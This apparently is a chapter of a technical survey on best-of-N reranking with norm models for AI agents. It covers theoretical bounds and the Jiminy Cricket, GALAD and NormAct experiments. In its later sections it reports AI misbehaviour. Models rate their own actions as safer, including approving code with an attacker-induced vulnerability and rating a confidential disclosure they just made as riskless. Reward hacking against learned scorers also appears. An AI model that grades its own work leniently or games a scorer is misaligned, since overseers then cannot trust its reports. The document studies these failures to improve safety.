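A best-of-N reranker can only choose an action that the generator has drawn. If the generator draws an action with probability g, the reranker chooses it with probability at most 1 − (1 − g)^N, which is never more than N × g. Choosing among ten candidates can therefore make an action at most ten times as likely as it is in a single draw. This limits both the good and the harm the method can do. If the generator draws a catastrophic action with probability one in a million, a reranker with ten candidates will choose it with probability at most one in 100,000, however wrongly the norm model scores it.

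Researchers usually measure the distance between the reranked agent and its generator by the *KL divergence*. If q(a) is the probability that the reranker chooses action a, then

KL = Σ_a q(a) × ln(q(a) / g(a))

A value of 0 means that reranking changes nothing. Since q(a) is at most N × g(a), the KL divergence is at most ln N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a tighter limit:

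KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the original generator is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.40 for ten draws and 2.43 for thirty. Several earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a generator has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N soon picks the better one nearly every time, and the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing.

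The formula is close to exact when the same output rarely comes up twice, as with long chatbot replies, but agents often repeat themselves. In the ALFWorld experiment with Qwen3-4B, all 16 responses gave the same command in 44% of situations, so no reranker could have changed the agent's next command there. The formula therefore probably overestimates how much reranking changes an agent's behavior.

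Beirami and colleagues also show that the chosen output scores higher than a single fresh draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This limit is 80% for four candidates, 91% for ten and 97% for thirty, so most of the improvement on this measure comes from the first few candidates.

### How many candidates are too many

Choosing among N candidates makes no output more than N times as likely, which also limits how much a scorer's errors can grow under selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a scorer whose root-mean-square error on ordinary draws is ε. Its mean squared error on the chosen outputs is at most N × ε², so its root-mean-square error is at most √N × ε. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error on the chosen action could be as high as 0.16 with ten candidates and 0.5 with 100.

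They combine this with coverage into a limit on the *regret*, which is how far the average true score of the choice falls short of a target. Leaving out constant factors, and with scores between 0 and 1, it is

regret ≲ C × ln(1/ε) / N + √N × ε

C measures how rare the target's outputs are among the generator's draws. If the target always takes one action that the generator draws with probability p, then C = 1/p. As N grows, the coverage term shrinks and the error term increases, so an intermediate N is best. The best N grows roughly as (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the scorer's error justifies about 1.6 times as many candidates. This is a worst-case guarantee. Huang, Block and colleagues construct cases where the loss from errors does grow with √N, but a scorer whose errors are small even on unusual outputs would lose much less.

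Since the optimal N depends on quantities that developers usually don't know, the researchers also propose a method that tolerates a large N. Instead of taking the highest score s, it selects each candidate with a probability proportional to

max(0, (s − λ) / β)

β sets how cautious the method is, and the software calculates the cutoff λ so that these values average 1. Consider the three steps for the robot with a sleeping father in the room, with norm scores of 0.30 for vacuuming, 0.90 for sweeping and 0.99 for waiting. With β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.645. The robot never vacuums, sweeps 42.5% of the time and waits 57.5% of the time. Best-of-N would always wait, based on a difference of 0.09 that may only be noise.

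Huang, Block and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose and then fell, while the accuracy of the cautious method stayed about the same or improved. But the cautious method adds a setting, β, that developers have to tune.

*Soft best-of-N*, which Khalaf and colleagues study, is simpler. It picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(κ × s), where a larger κ favors high scores more strongly. For the same three steps, κ = 5 gives vacuuming a 2% chance, sweeping 38% and waiting 60%. Unlike the cutoff method, it leaves every candidate some chance, so a developer who wants to rule out harmful actions would still need a threshold.

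Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm chooses κ or N. It requires true scores for a sample of outputs, which for a norm model would mean asking people to judge a set of proposed actions once. In one test with 60,000 responses to a single prompt, the scorer was correct except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant a worse response. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned soft version had a true score about 10% higher than plain best-of-N. They also trained small scorers on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model. Where reward hacking appeared, tuning κ kept the true score at its peak. Where a scorer always conflicted with the gold model, the best setting was to ignore the scorer.

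More training data for the scorer helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true scores of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2rM)})

The gain is how much selection raises the average true score, and K is the permitted KL divergence. M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the scorer's training data, and r is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For ten candidates, K is at most 1.40 and the limit on the gain is 1.67σ, while picking the candidate with the highest true score would gain 1.54σ on average. Since K grows roughly as ln N, the formula suggests that drawing ten times as many candidates is worthwhile only with about ten times as many comparisons.

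The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model to provide the gold scores. They trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the best gold score at any N up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with the square root of ln M. For the smallest scorer, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, too close to really separate the two, although the square root fit the larger scorers better. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The result held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

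All of these experiments measure the general quality of written answers, and most use a gold model in place of human judges. They also use far more candidates than agents do. CALM considers 30 to 40 commands, and a robot might consider five plans. With so few candidates, a few blind spots matter less than at N = 1,000, but the table with one blind spot per 100 draws already shows a loss between 10 and 30 candidates.

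### The Jiminy Cricket experiment

The Jiminy Cricket experiments directly test whether coverage or scorer error matters more, because Hendrycks and colleagues ran the same agent without a filter, with a learned norm model and with an oracle scorer. They retrained CALM's generator without the benchmark's games, so it had not seen their solutions. Each version of the agent trained for 15,000 steps from each of five starting points in each of 25 games, a total of 125 experiments per version, with at most 100 actions per playthrough. Throughout training, the filter subtracted a fixed penalty from the Q-values of flagged actions.

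| Agent | Immorality | Percent Completion | Immorality per percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM's candidates with untrained Q-values | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| CALM without a filter | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| CALM with the learned norm model | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| CALM with the oracle scorer | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| Human experts' solutions | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

The oracle removed 96% of the harm with almost no loss of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to situations that CALM "cannot avoid", meaning that the generator proposed no harmless action. These coverage failures therefore account for about 0.13 of the 1.90 harm left by the learned norm model, and scorer error accounts for the other 93%. With these games and this generator, a better norm model would have helped far more than extra candidates.

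The remaining harm was unevenly spread, as in the example where half of the situations have p = 0, and three of the 25 games accounted for 62% of it. In *The Witness*, a murder mystery, the oracle reduced Immorality only from 1.85 to 1.06, so coverage was a serious limit there.

The learned norm model reduced average Immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, according to the paper's tables, although its text gives a reduction of 64%. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games according to the results for individual games, and in 23 according to the text. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, accounted for about half of the total reduction. In the other 23, Immorality fell by 26%. In *Starcross*, where the reduction was largest, neither agent earned any points on average.

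A separate test of the classifier shows why it removed so little. The researchers generated 100 commands with CALM at every step of the human experts' solutions. In random pairs of one immoral and one other command, the classifier gave the immoral command the worse score 72.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of the commands that weren't immoral, which makes t = 0.9. The paper doesn't report f at this threshold. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the classifier caught only about a third of the immoral commands, so f is about 0.67 and the filter improved the odds by a factor of 1.3 instead of the 9 in the earlier example.

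### Other ways of using the same norm scores

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried variants of the agent.

| Variant | Scorer | Immorality | Percent Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty on Q-values | Learned | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Flat penalty on Q-values | Oracle | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Penalty on rewards | Learned | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Penalty on rewards | Oracle | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Soft penalty without a threshold | Learned | 2.42 | 3.08 |
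| Flat penalty on Q-values | Pleasantness classifier | 2.44 | 3.96 |

The soft penalty subtracts 10 times the classifier's score from the Q-value, so it also affects harmless commands. CALM chooses commands randomly, with probabilities that depend exponentially on their Q-values. If the classifier rates "go east" 0.1 worse than "go west" for no good reason, the odds of choosing "go east" over "go west" fall by a factor of 2.7. This probably explains why the soft version made less progress. The threshold removes such differences by treating all commands on the same side of it alike.

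The reward penalty trains the agent to avoid immoral actions by subtracting 0.5 from its reward for each one. With the oracle, this left nearly ten times as much harm as the flat penalty did. One reason may be that the games award points for some harmful actions, often more than the penalty subtracts. The agent also has to do harm before it can learn to avoid it, while the flat penalty blocks flagged actions from the start. However, a reward penalty can account for harm that becomes apparent only after the agent acts.

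Training with the filter on may also explain why the flat penalty reduced CALM's progress so little. Like the MACHIAVELLI agent that learned with a penalty, CALM could find other ways to score points.

### What the experiment leaves open

The small loss of progress is only weakly reassuring, because all the trained agents completed less than 4% of the games. The experts' solutions avoid most unnecessary harm and still have an average Immorality of 14.12, or 22.76 when they start from the beginning of the game, so finishing the games apparently requires a fair amount of harm. The oracle agent did less harm per point than the experts, but it only earned the points that were easiest to reach from each starting point. An agent that got further would more often need a candidate that is harmless and also solves the puzzle, which is rarer than one that is only harmless.

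The metric also favors filtering because it counts only harmful acts against others, which an agent can usually avoid by walking away. An agent that ignores someone in need of help gets no penalty. The oracle also uses the same labels as the metric, so its score is a best case.

Newer agents play these games much better. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same 25 games with the same harm labels. The models played for up to 500 steps, could return to earlier saved positions, and had the official hint booklets in half of the runs. *TextQuests* measured progress by story checkpoints instead of points, so its percentages aren't comparable with CALM's.

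| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 15.9 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |

GPT-5's harm without hints was about 3.4 per 100 steps, close to the unfiltered CALM's 3.13 per playthrough of at most 100 actions. More progress did not always mean more harm. With hints, o3 got about twice as far and did slightly less harm, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 61% more harm. Phan and colleagues did not add a norm model or an oracle scorer, so their results don't show how much progress an agent that can get through most of a game would lose with a perfect filter.

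## How the generator's own biases reach the chosen action

The more often the generator proposes acceptable actions, the more likely it is that a candidate that passes the norm model is acceptable. The generator's biases can therefore affect the chosen action even when the norm model works as intended. The generator may propose violations so often that some get through, or it may never propose the considerate option, leaving no good candidate to choose. The two models may also share blind spots, so that the norm model passes the violations the generator tends to propose.

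### A generator that proposes too many violations

Ammanabrolu and colleagues built an agent in which the norm model does its work before the game starts. They call it GALAD, short for Game-value Alignment through Action Distillation. It plays the 25 Jiminy Cricket games much as CALM does, with a GPT-2 model proposing 40 commands per step. The difference lies in how the researchers trained GPT-2. Each training example pairs a situation with a command that fits it. Delphi, the norm model trained on 1.7 million everyday judgments, read every example and estimated the probability that the command was bad. The researchers used this probability to shrink the example's influence:

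loss = λ × (1 − P(bad | situation, command)) × (−log P_gen(command | situation))

The last factor is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the generator gives the command a higher probability. λ is a constant, the same for every example. An example has full weight if Delphi gives the command a probability of 0 of being bad, and no effect on the generator if that probability is 1. Delphi is about 100 times the size of the generator, so calling it at every step of a game would be very slow. With this method, known as *distillation*, Delphi processes each training example once and isn't used again.

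A generator that fitted this loss perfectly would give each command a probability proportional to

(share of the examples with this command) × (1 − P(bad))

This applies the product rule, with Delphi's norm score as the second factor, before the generator draws any candidates. Suppose 80 of 100 players kill a guard and 20 talk to him, and Delphi's probability of "bad" is 0.9 for killing and 0.05 for talking. Killing then falls from 80% of the draws to 30%. But if 99 players kill the guard and one talks to him, killing falls only from 99% to 91%. If no player talks to him, the weighting can't add that option, although the network may still learn it from similar scenes in other games.

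The training data can matter as much as the reranker. Ammanabrolu and colleagues added about 464,000 examples from JerichoWorld to the roughly 224,000 from CALM's game transcripts. JerichoWorld contains the valid commands at each step of 31 games, recorded by software that knows the winning solutions. The researchers made sure that neither collection shared a game with Jiminy Cricket. The table shows the average results over the 25 games and five runs.

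| Generator's training data | Norm model during play | Harm | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts (CALM) | None | 2.35 | 3.48 |
| Transcripts | RoBERTa | 1.48 | 3.39 |
| Transcripts and JerichoWorld | RoBERTa | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| Both, weighted by Delphi (GALAD) | None | 1.26 | 3.76 |
| Both, weighted by Delphi | Small Delphi, as a reranker | 1.33 | 3.54 |
| Both, weighted by Delphi | Small Delphi, as a penalty on rewards | 1.53 | 2.45 |
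| Both, weighted by Delphi | Oracle scorer | 0.45 | 3.52 |
| Both, with the weighting reversed | None | 2.20 | 3.49 |

The second and third rows use the same reranker. The generator's extra data raised completion from 3.39 to 3.62 and harm from 1.48 to 2.16. The RoBERTa filter had lowered CALM's harm by 0.87, and the extra data undid almost four fifths of that reduction. Harm rose in 19 of the 25 games, and a quarter of the total increase came from *Moonmist*, where it went from 1.77 to 5.95.

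Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that the data skew the generator towards harmful commands. One reason may be that JerichoWorld lists every command that changes the game, which would include hitting people and taking their belongings. An agent that gets further also has more opportunities to do harm, but completion rose by only 7%, so this probably explains little of the increase in harm. The researchers didn't test the larger generator without a norm model, so it is unclear whether it proposed more violations or just violations that RoBERTa was worse at recognizing.

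The paper reports a 31.4% increase in harm, which is roughly the difference of 0.68 divided by the higher figure, 2.16. Measured from the starting point of 1.48, harm rose by 46%. The abstract's claim that GALAD reduces harmful behavior by 25% refers to harm divided by completion, which fell from 0.44 for the filtered CALM agent to 0.33 for GALAD. Harm itself fell from 1.48 to 1.26, or 15%.

These harm scores are also on a different scale from the ones in the original Jiminy Cricket paper. Ammanabrolu and colleagues count every harmful act equally, whether theft or murder, and include harm to the agent itself. In an appendix, they recalculate the scores with the original metric. The filtered CALM agent then scores 1.98 and GALAD 1.66, a reduction of 16%. Comparing GALAD's 1.26 with the 1.90 that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for the filtered CALM agent would overstate the reduction as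 34%.

GALAD has no reranker during play. When the researchers added one, using a version of Delphi with fewer than a billion parameters, harm didn't fall (1.33 with it, 1.26 without), completion dropped slightly, and the agent took up to five times as long to run. They argue that an agent learns less well when a second signal interferes with its search for points. Another possible explanation is that the small Delphi learned from the same judgments as the large one that had already shaped the generator, so the violations GALAD still proposed were probably ones that Delphi's training data doesn't teach a model to recognize. The oracle's result fits this explanation, since its 64% cut in harm shows that the agent could have avoided many violations. The small Delphi may also have been too weak.

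Even with the oracle, GALAD scored 0.53 for harm on the original scale, whereas CALM with the oracle scored 0.13 in the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues. This may be partly due to how GALAD draws its candidates. CALM's beam search returns 30 different commands, but nucleus sampling can return the same command many times, so GALAD's 40 draws may contain fewer distinct commands. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so this is only a guess.

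### Considerate options that never appear

Many norms in shared homes and streets call for an extra step or a detour. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robot planners follow such norms when nobody mentions them.

The researchers built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In one task, the robot has to reach a trash bin across a road, with a crosswalk nearby. In another, it has to mop a dirty floor, and the mop has a place where it belongs. The planner receives the goal, an image from the robot's viewpoint, a second image with numbered objects, and a list of actions such as moving, taking, speaking and waiting. It returns a sequence of steps, and after seeing the result it can plan again, up to three times in total. Automatic checks then determine whether the robot reached the goal and, separately, whether it followed the norm. The researchers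 confirmed that every scene has at least one sequence that does both.

Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as planners on each scene once with no hint, once with a general reminder (such as to follow traffic rules) and once with the exact rule (such as to use the crosswalk). The table shows how often the planners followed the norm.

| Task | No hint | General reminder | Exact rule |
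|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Ask for directions without interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Leave a friend's belongings alone | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Turn off a running tap | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Wait in line | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Put the mop back | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
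| Wash the bowl after eating | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |

Without a hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of the trials, and in 47% they reached it while breaking the norm. When the prompt stated the norm, they wrote an acceptable plan in 63.8% of the trials. So in roughly 39% of the trials, the planner could have written a considerate plan but didn't. In the remaining failures, the planner broke the norm even though the prompt stated it.

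The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to sort the failures by cause. Failures to notice the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials without a hint to 12.5% with the exact rule. Failures in which the planner gave up either the goal or the norm to satisfy the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. One of the researchers checked 120 cases and agreed with the label in 97, so the categories are only approximate.

In both tasks with 0%, the considerate act comes after the goal, when the floor is already clean or the robot has already eaten the bread. A trial ends once the planner judges the task complete, so it probably ends before the robot tidies up. Some of these norms are also debatable, since leaving a mop out to dry isn't clearly wrong.

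Drawing more plans would not help much in such cases. Each planner wrote only one plan per scene, so NormAct doesn't directly measure coverage, the chance that a set of candidates contains an acceptable plan, but the success rates can be used to estimate it. Without a hint, the planners never washed the bowl in 150 trials. If the true rate were above about 2%, there would have been at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. Even at 2%, ten independent draws would contain an acceptable plan only 18% of the time, and thirty draws 45% of the time. With the exact rule in the prompt, the rate is 42.7%, and five draws would contain an acceptable plan 94% of the time if the rate were the same in every scene. Adding one sentence to the prompt would therefore help far more than drawing more candidates, but only if the developer knows which rule to write.

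To find out what the planners were missing, Zhao and colleagues tried other hints with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Hint | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Hint written by a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
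| Exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Software picked the five norms that best matched the task, the visible objects and the location from NormBank, a database of more than 150,000 norms, but they barely helped. A description of the scene, for example that several people are already standing in line near the pickup point, worked almost as well as the rule itself. The researchers conclude that planners have more trouble noticing the relevant evidence in the image than recalling the norm. The result is suggestive but overstated, because they didn't check whether the retrieved norms were relevant, and some of the descriptions come close to stating the rule. The description for the bedroom task includes an instruction to consider whether to enter.

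The small model, NormPredictor, has 2 billion parameters and uses the image and the goal to write a short hint about the scene and the norm that applies. It named the right norm in 67.3% of the scenes. Zhao and colleagues had trained it on 1,100 generated images, 100 for each of the same eleven tasks, so it may have learned little more than which rule belongs to which task. When they withheld the image from NormPredictor, Gemini still followed the norm 36.7% of the time, compared with 21.6% without a hint, so some of the benefit comes from the wording of the goal alone. NormPredictor would probably help much less with a norm outside these eleven tasks. The researchers didn't test whether a planner could write such a hint for itself.

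A developer who produces a description of the scene could also give it to the norm model. Otherwise the norm model has only the plan's steps, which don't show that the robot left a dirty bowl behind.

### A scorer that shares the generator's blind spots

The easiest way to get a norm score is to ask the model that proposed the actions to rate them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that the score depends on where in the conversation the model is asked for it. They tested ten language models on tasks such as writing code and handling email. In the baseline, a model rated an action presented in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the action appeared as the model's own earlier output, or the model wrote and rated it within one response. Everything else about the action stayed the same.

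The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change containing a vulnerability that an attacker's planted comment had induced. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just disclosed the document. Changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

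The bias raised the scores of bad actions more than those of good ones, so it could change their ranking. Khullar and colleagues measured this with code changes, or patches, written by GPT-5, some of which failed the software's tests. In a new conversation, GPT-5 rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This dropped to 92% when it rated the patches in a later turn of the conversation where it wrote them, and to 89% when it wrote and rated them in one response. A reranker comparing a working patch with a failing one would therefore put them in the wrong order 8 to 11 times in 100 instead of once.

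Explicitly telling a model that it wrote the patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. More reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias either. The bias often disappeared when a model rated somebody else's patches in the same format, so a developer who tests a scorer on a fixed set of examples could miss it. The remedy is to score each candidate in a new conversation. This takes more compute, because the scorer has to read the situation again, and it rules out prompts that ask for several actions and their ratings in one response.

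A new conversation doesn't remove all favoritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked several models' answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also favor models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges don't. Judges that work with images, as many robot planners do, show a similar bias. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), all the judges favored their own outputs, though GPT-4o did so only slightly.

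The effect of this bias depends on the rule that combines the scores. If all candidates come from one generator and the scorer gives each the same bonus, the candidate with the highest norm score stays the same. But the bonus can change which candidates pass a threshold. For example, the robot can vacuum next to a sleeping father, with a norm score of 0.30, or sweep quietly, with a score of 0.90. If the threshold is 0.5, a bonus of 0.25 lifts vacuuming to 0.55, and the robot vacuums because that step has the higher task score. When candidates come from several models and only some get the bonus, it can also change their ranking.

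*Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists earlier studies that link self-preference to how probable the judge finds a text. This proposed cause would affect the ranking even with a single generator. If the norm score rises with this probability, it partly repeats the generator's own preferences, and multiplying it by a task score based on the same probabilities counts those preferences twice. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identified text style as one factor that developers can use to reduce the bias. Rewriting all candidates in the same plain style before scoring them may therefore help, as long as the rewriting doesn't soften the actions they describe.

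A scorer from another company may still miss the generator's mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

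Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the others' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Something similar could happen in a reranker. If a generator proposes mixing two cleaning products because it has not learned that the fumes are toxic, a scoring model from the same company is likely to approve.

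Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel of judges adds. They calculated the correlation ρ between the judges' errors and converted a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, averaging 92% against 63% for the small models, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a dataset about the safety of answers, the correlation among these three was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average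 single judge.

The earlier example of two filters shows how these correlations affect a reranker. In it, 10% of candidates are acceptable, and each filter passes 90% of the acceptable candidates and 10% of the unacceptable ones. If the filters' errors have a correlation of ρ within each group, the share of unacceptable candidates that pass both is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Correlation of errors | Unacceptable candidates that pass both filters | Share of passing candidates that are acceptable |
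|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.07 | 1.6% | 85% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 61% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 50% |

The value of 0.07 is the average correlation Hossain and colleagues found between a frontier model and a small open one. Mixing the two kinds provides more independent evidence, but small models are much less accurate, so a real pair would do worse than the table suggests. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the three frontier models alone scored higher than a mixed panel of eleven on general questions (93.3% against 91.5%) but lower on the safety data (68.0% against 71.3%).

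A different type of scorer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models and found that both made many of the same errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's most confident mistakes. The researchers list several possible causes, including shared training data and disagreement among the human raters, but couldn't separate their effects.

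These experiments concern answers, code and risk ratings, and none measured how often a planner and a norm model miss the same social norm. The closest evidence is still GALAD, where a small Delphi model did not improve a generator trained with Delphi, although the oracle did.

### Cultural skew that both models can share

Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi's training data, the games and the annotations all "heavily skew towards Western cultural and social norms". Of the 71 crowdworkers who checked the game labels, 70% were white and 66% described themselves as liberal or moderately liberal. In GALAD, the skew passes from Delphi into the generator. Because the harm labels come from a similar group of people, an agent could offend people outside Western cultures without getting a worse score on the benchmark.

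A generator trained mostly on Western text might have a robot in India offer bread with its left hand in all five candidates. Delphi would probably approve them all, since it misjudges eating with the left hand there. Drawing more candidates wouldn't help much, because few of them would mention a hand at all.

Models from different developers may make the same errors in moral judgment. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' judgments with two international surveys of moral attitudes, the World Values Survey and one by the Pew Research Center. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions often matched the surveys better. However, models with different architectures made large errors on some topics, including political violence and wife-beating. On those topics, a developer who replaced the norm model could easily get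 the same error.

Running the agent in the local language may not solve the problem. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) measured how often models changed their verdict on whether an act is permissible when given the same moral scenarios in different languages. Verdicts differed between languages, but the pattern of disagreement didn't systematically follow the language in which the original labels were collected. Translating a candidate into Hindi may therefore change its norm score without bringing it closer to what people in India think. Judgments from people who live where the agent will work would be a better guide, and Zhao and colleagues recommend involving these communities before deployment.

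### Do language models lean towards acceptable behavior anyway?

One objection is that the generator's biases may mostly be helpful. Language models learn from text in which most people behave reasonably, and developers then train them to avoid harm. If 90% of the generator's draws are acceptable, 99% of the candidates that pass the filter in the example above are acceptable, and the filter's mistakes hardly matter.

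Some evidence from the text games supports this. Ammanabrolu and colleagues also tested NAIL, an agent that follows hand-written rules instead of learning commands from human players. NAIL scored 2.74 for harm. CALM, without any norm model, scored 2.35, did less harm than NAIL in 15 of the 25 games, and completed almost four times as much of the games. Reversing GALAD's weighting to favor commands that Delphi considers bad also reduced its progress, from 3.76 to 3.49. The researchers conclude that considerate behavior is the better default when in doubt.

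The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt that players' commands lean strongly towards acceptable behavior. If they did, reversing the weighting should have made the generator much more harmful than CALM, which had simply learned from what players type. Instead, the generator with reversed weighting did slightly less harm (2.20 against 2.35). The comparison is rough because the two generators had different training data. In MACHIAVELLI, where the game supplies the options, LLaMA 2 committed about as many violations as an agent choosing at random.

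The planners in NormAct are much newer, yet they followed the unstated norm in only a quarter of the trials. The violations were mild, such as leaving a tap running, so the experiment doesn't show how often these models would propose something dangerous. Results also varied widely by norm. Planners usually asked a person who was free for directions instead of interrupting a conversation, perhaps because that is also the easiest way to get an answer. They did much worse when the norm required an extra step after the task was done. They turned off the tap in about a fifth of the trials and never put the mop back or washed the bowl. By default, the planners seem to behave considerately when that is the ordinary way to reach the goal, and much less often when it takes extra effort.

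## What to do when no candidate is acceptable

If a generator seldom proposes acceptable actions, sometimes every candidate will fail the norm check. The agent's software can then look for better candidates or use an action its developers chose beforehand. The table shows how each option affects the acceptable rate p and the number of candidates N, and how many extra model calls it takes.

| Response | Effect | Extra calls at this step |
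|---|---|---|
| Draw N more candidates | Raises N only | N generator calls, N norm scores |
| Ask for k different options in one request | Raises N, may raise or lower p | 1 generator call, k norm scores |
| Write new actions from a predicted consequence | Raises p | 2N generator calls, 2N scores |
| Return the objection and ask for a revision | Raises p | 1 generator call and 1 norm check per revision |
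| Steer the generator token by token | Raises p | A norm score for every plausible next token |
| Carry out a fixed safe action | Avoids the choice | None |
| Retrain the generator | Raises p in later situations | None, but training beforehand |

Some candidates may be acceptable even when all of them fail the check. If a filter wrongly rejects 70% of harmless actions, as the combined MACHIAVELLI classifiers might, and its errors are independent, it would reject all of a set of five harmless candidates 17% of the time. A developer with such a filter should fix it before looking for better candidates.

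### Drawing again

Repeating the request is the simplest response, but the failure is evidence that p is low. Suppose again that p is 0.1 in half of the situations and 0 in the other half, and that the norm model is never wrong. If the first ten draws all fail, the probability that p is 0 rises from 50% to 74%, and ten more draws will produce an acceptable candidate only 17% of the time. After thirty failures, the next ten draws will produce one less than 3% of the time.

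Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes resampling less useful. According to *PRISM* (2026), post-trained models tend to return to the same outputs when sampled again. Beam search, which CALM uses, returns the same candidates every time.

Drawing candidates until one passes is also dangerous when the norm model makes mistakes. The agent always acts eventually, and with the filter from the earlier example and p = 0.1, it acts unacceptably half the time. Developers should therefore limit the number of draws and decide in advance what happens when the agent reaches the limit.

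### Asking for options that differ

The generator may know of an acceptable action and still almost never produce it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this problem to the people whose ratings developers use in post-training. These raters tend to prefer familiar text, even when two answers are equally good. The researchers model a rating as

r = r_true + α × ln P_base

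where r_true is how useful the answer really is, P_base is the probability that the model gave it before post-training, and α is the strength of the preference for the familiar. (A noise term is left out.) If training maximizes this rating but pays a cost β for moving away from the original model, the new probabilities are

P_new ∝ P_base^γ × exp(r_true / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The second factor is the same for equally useful actions, so among them training only raises the original probabilities to a power γ greater than 1. If three such actions had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and γ were 2, training would change these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Getting the rarest action would then take about five times as many draws.

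Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so the raters favoured typical text. The argument does not establish whether the typical action is the considerate one. If raters clearly prefer the considerate action, r_true is higher for it and training makes it more likely.

One way to get more varied candidates is to ask the model for several answers in one request, each with its probability. One version asks for five answers that each have a probability below 0.10. Getting N candidates takes N/k requests for k answers each, instead of N requests. In creative writing, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, diversity kept rising as the probability limit was lowered. Asking for too many answers at once reduced quality.

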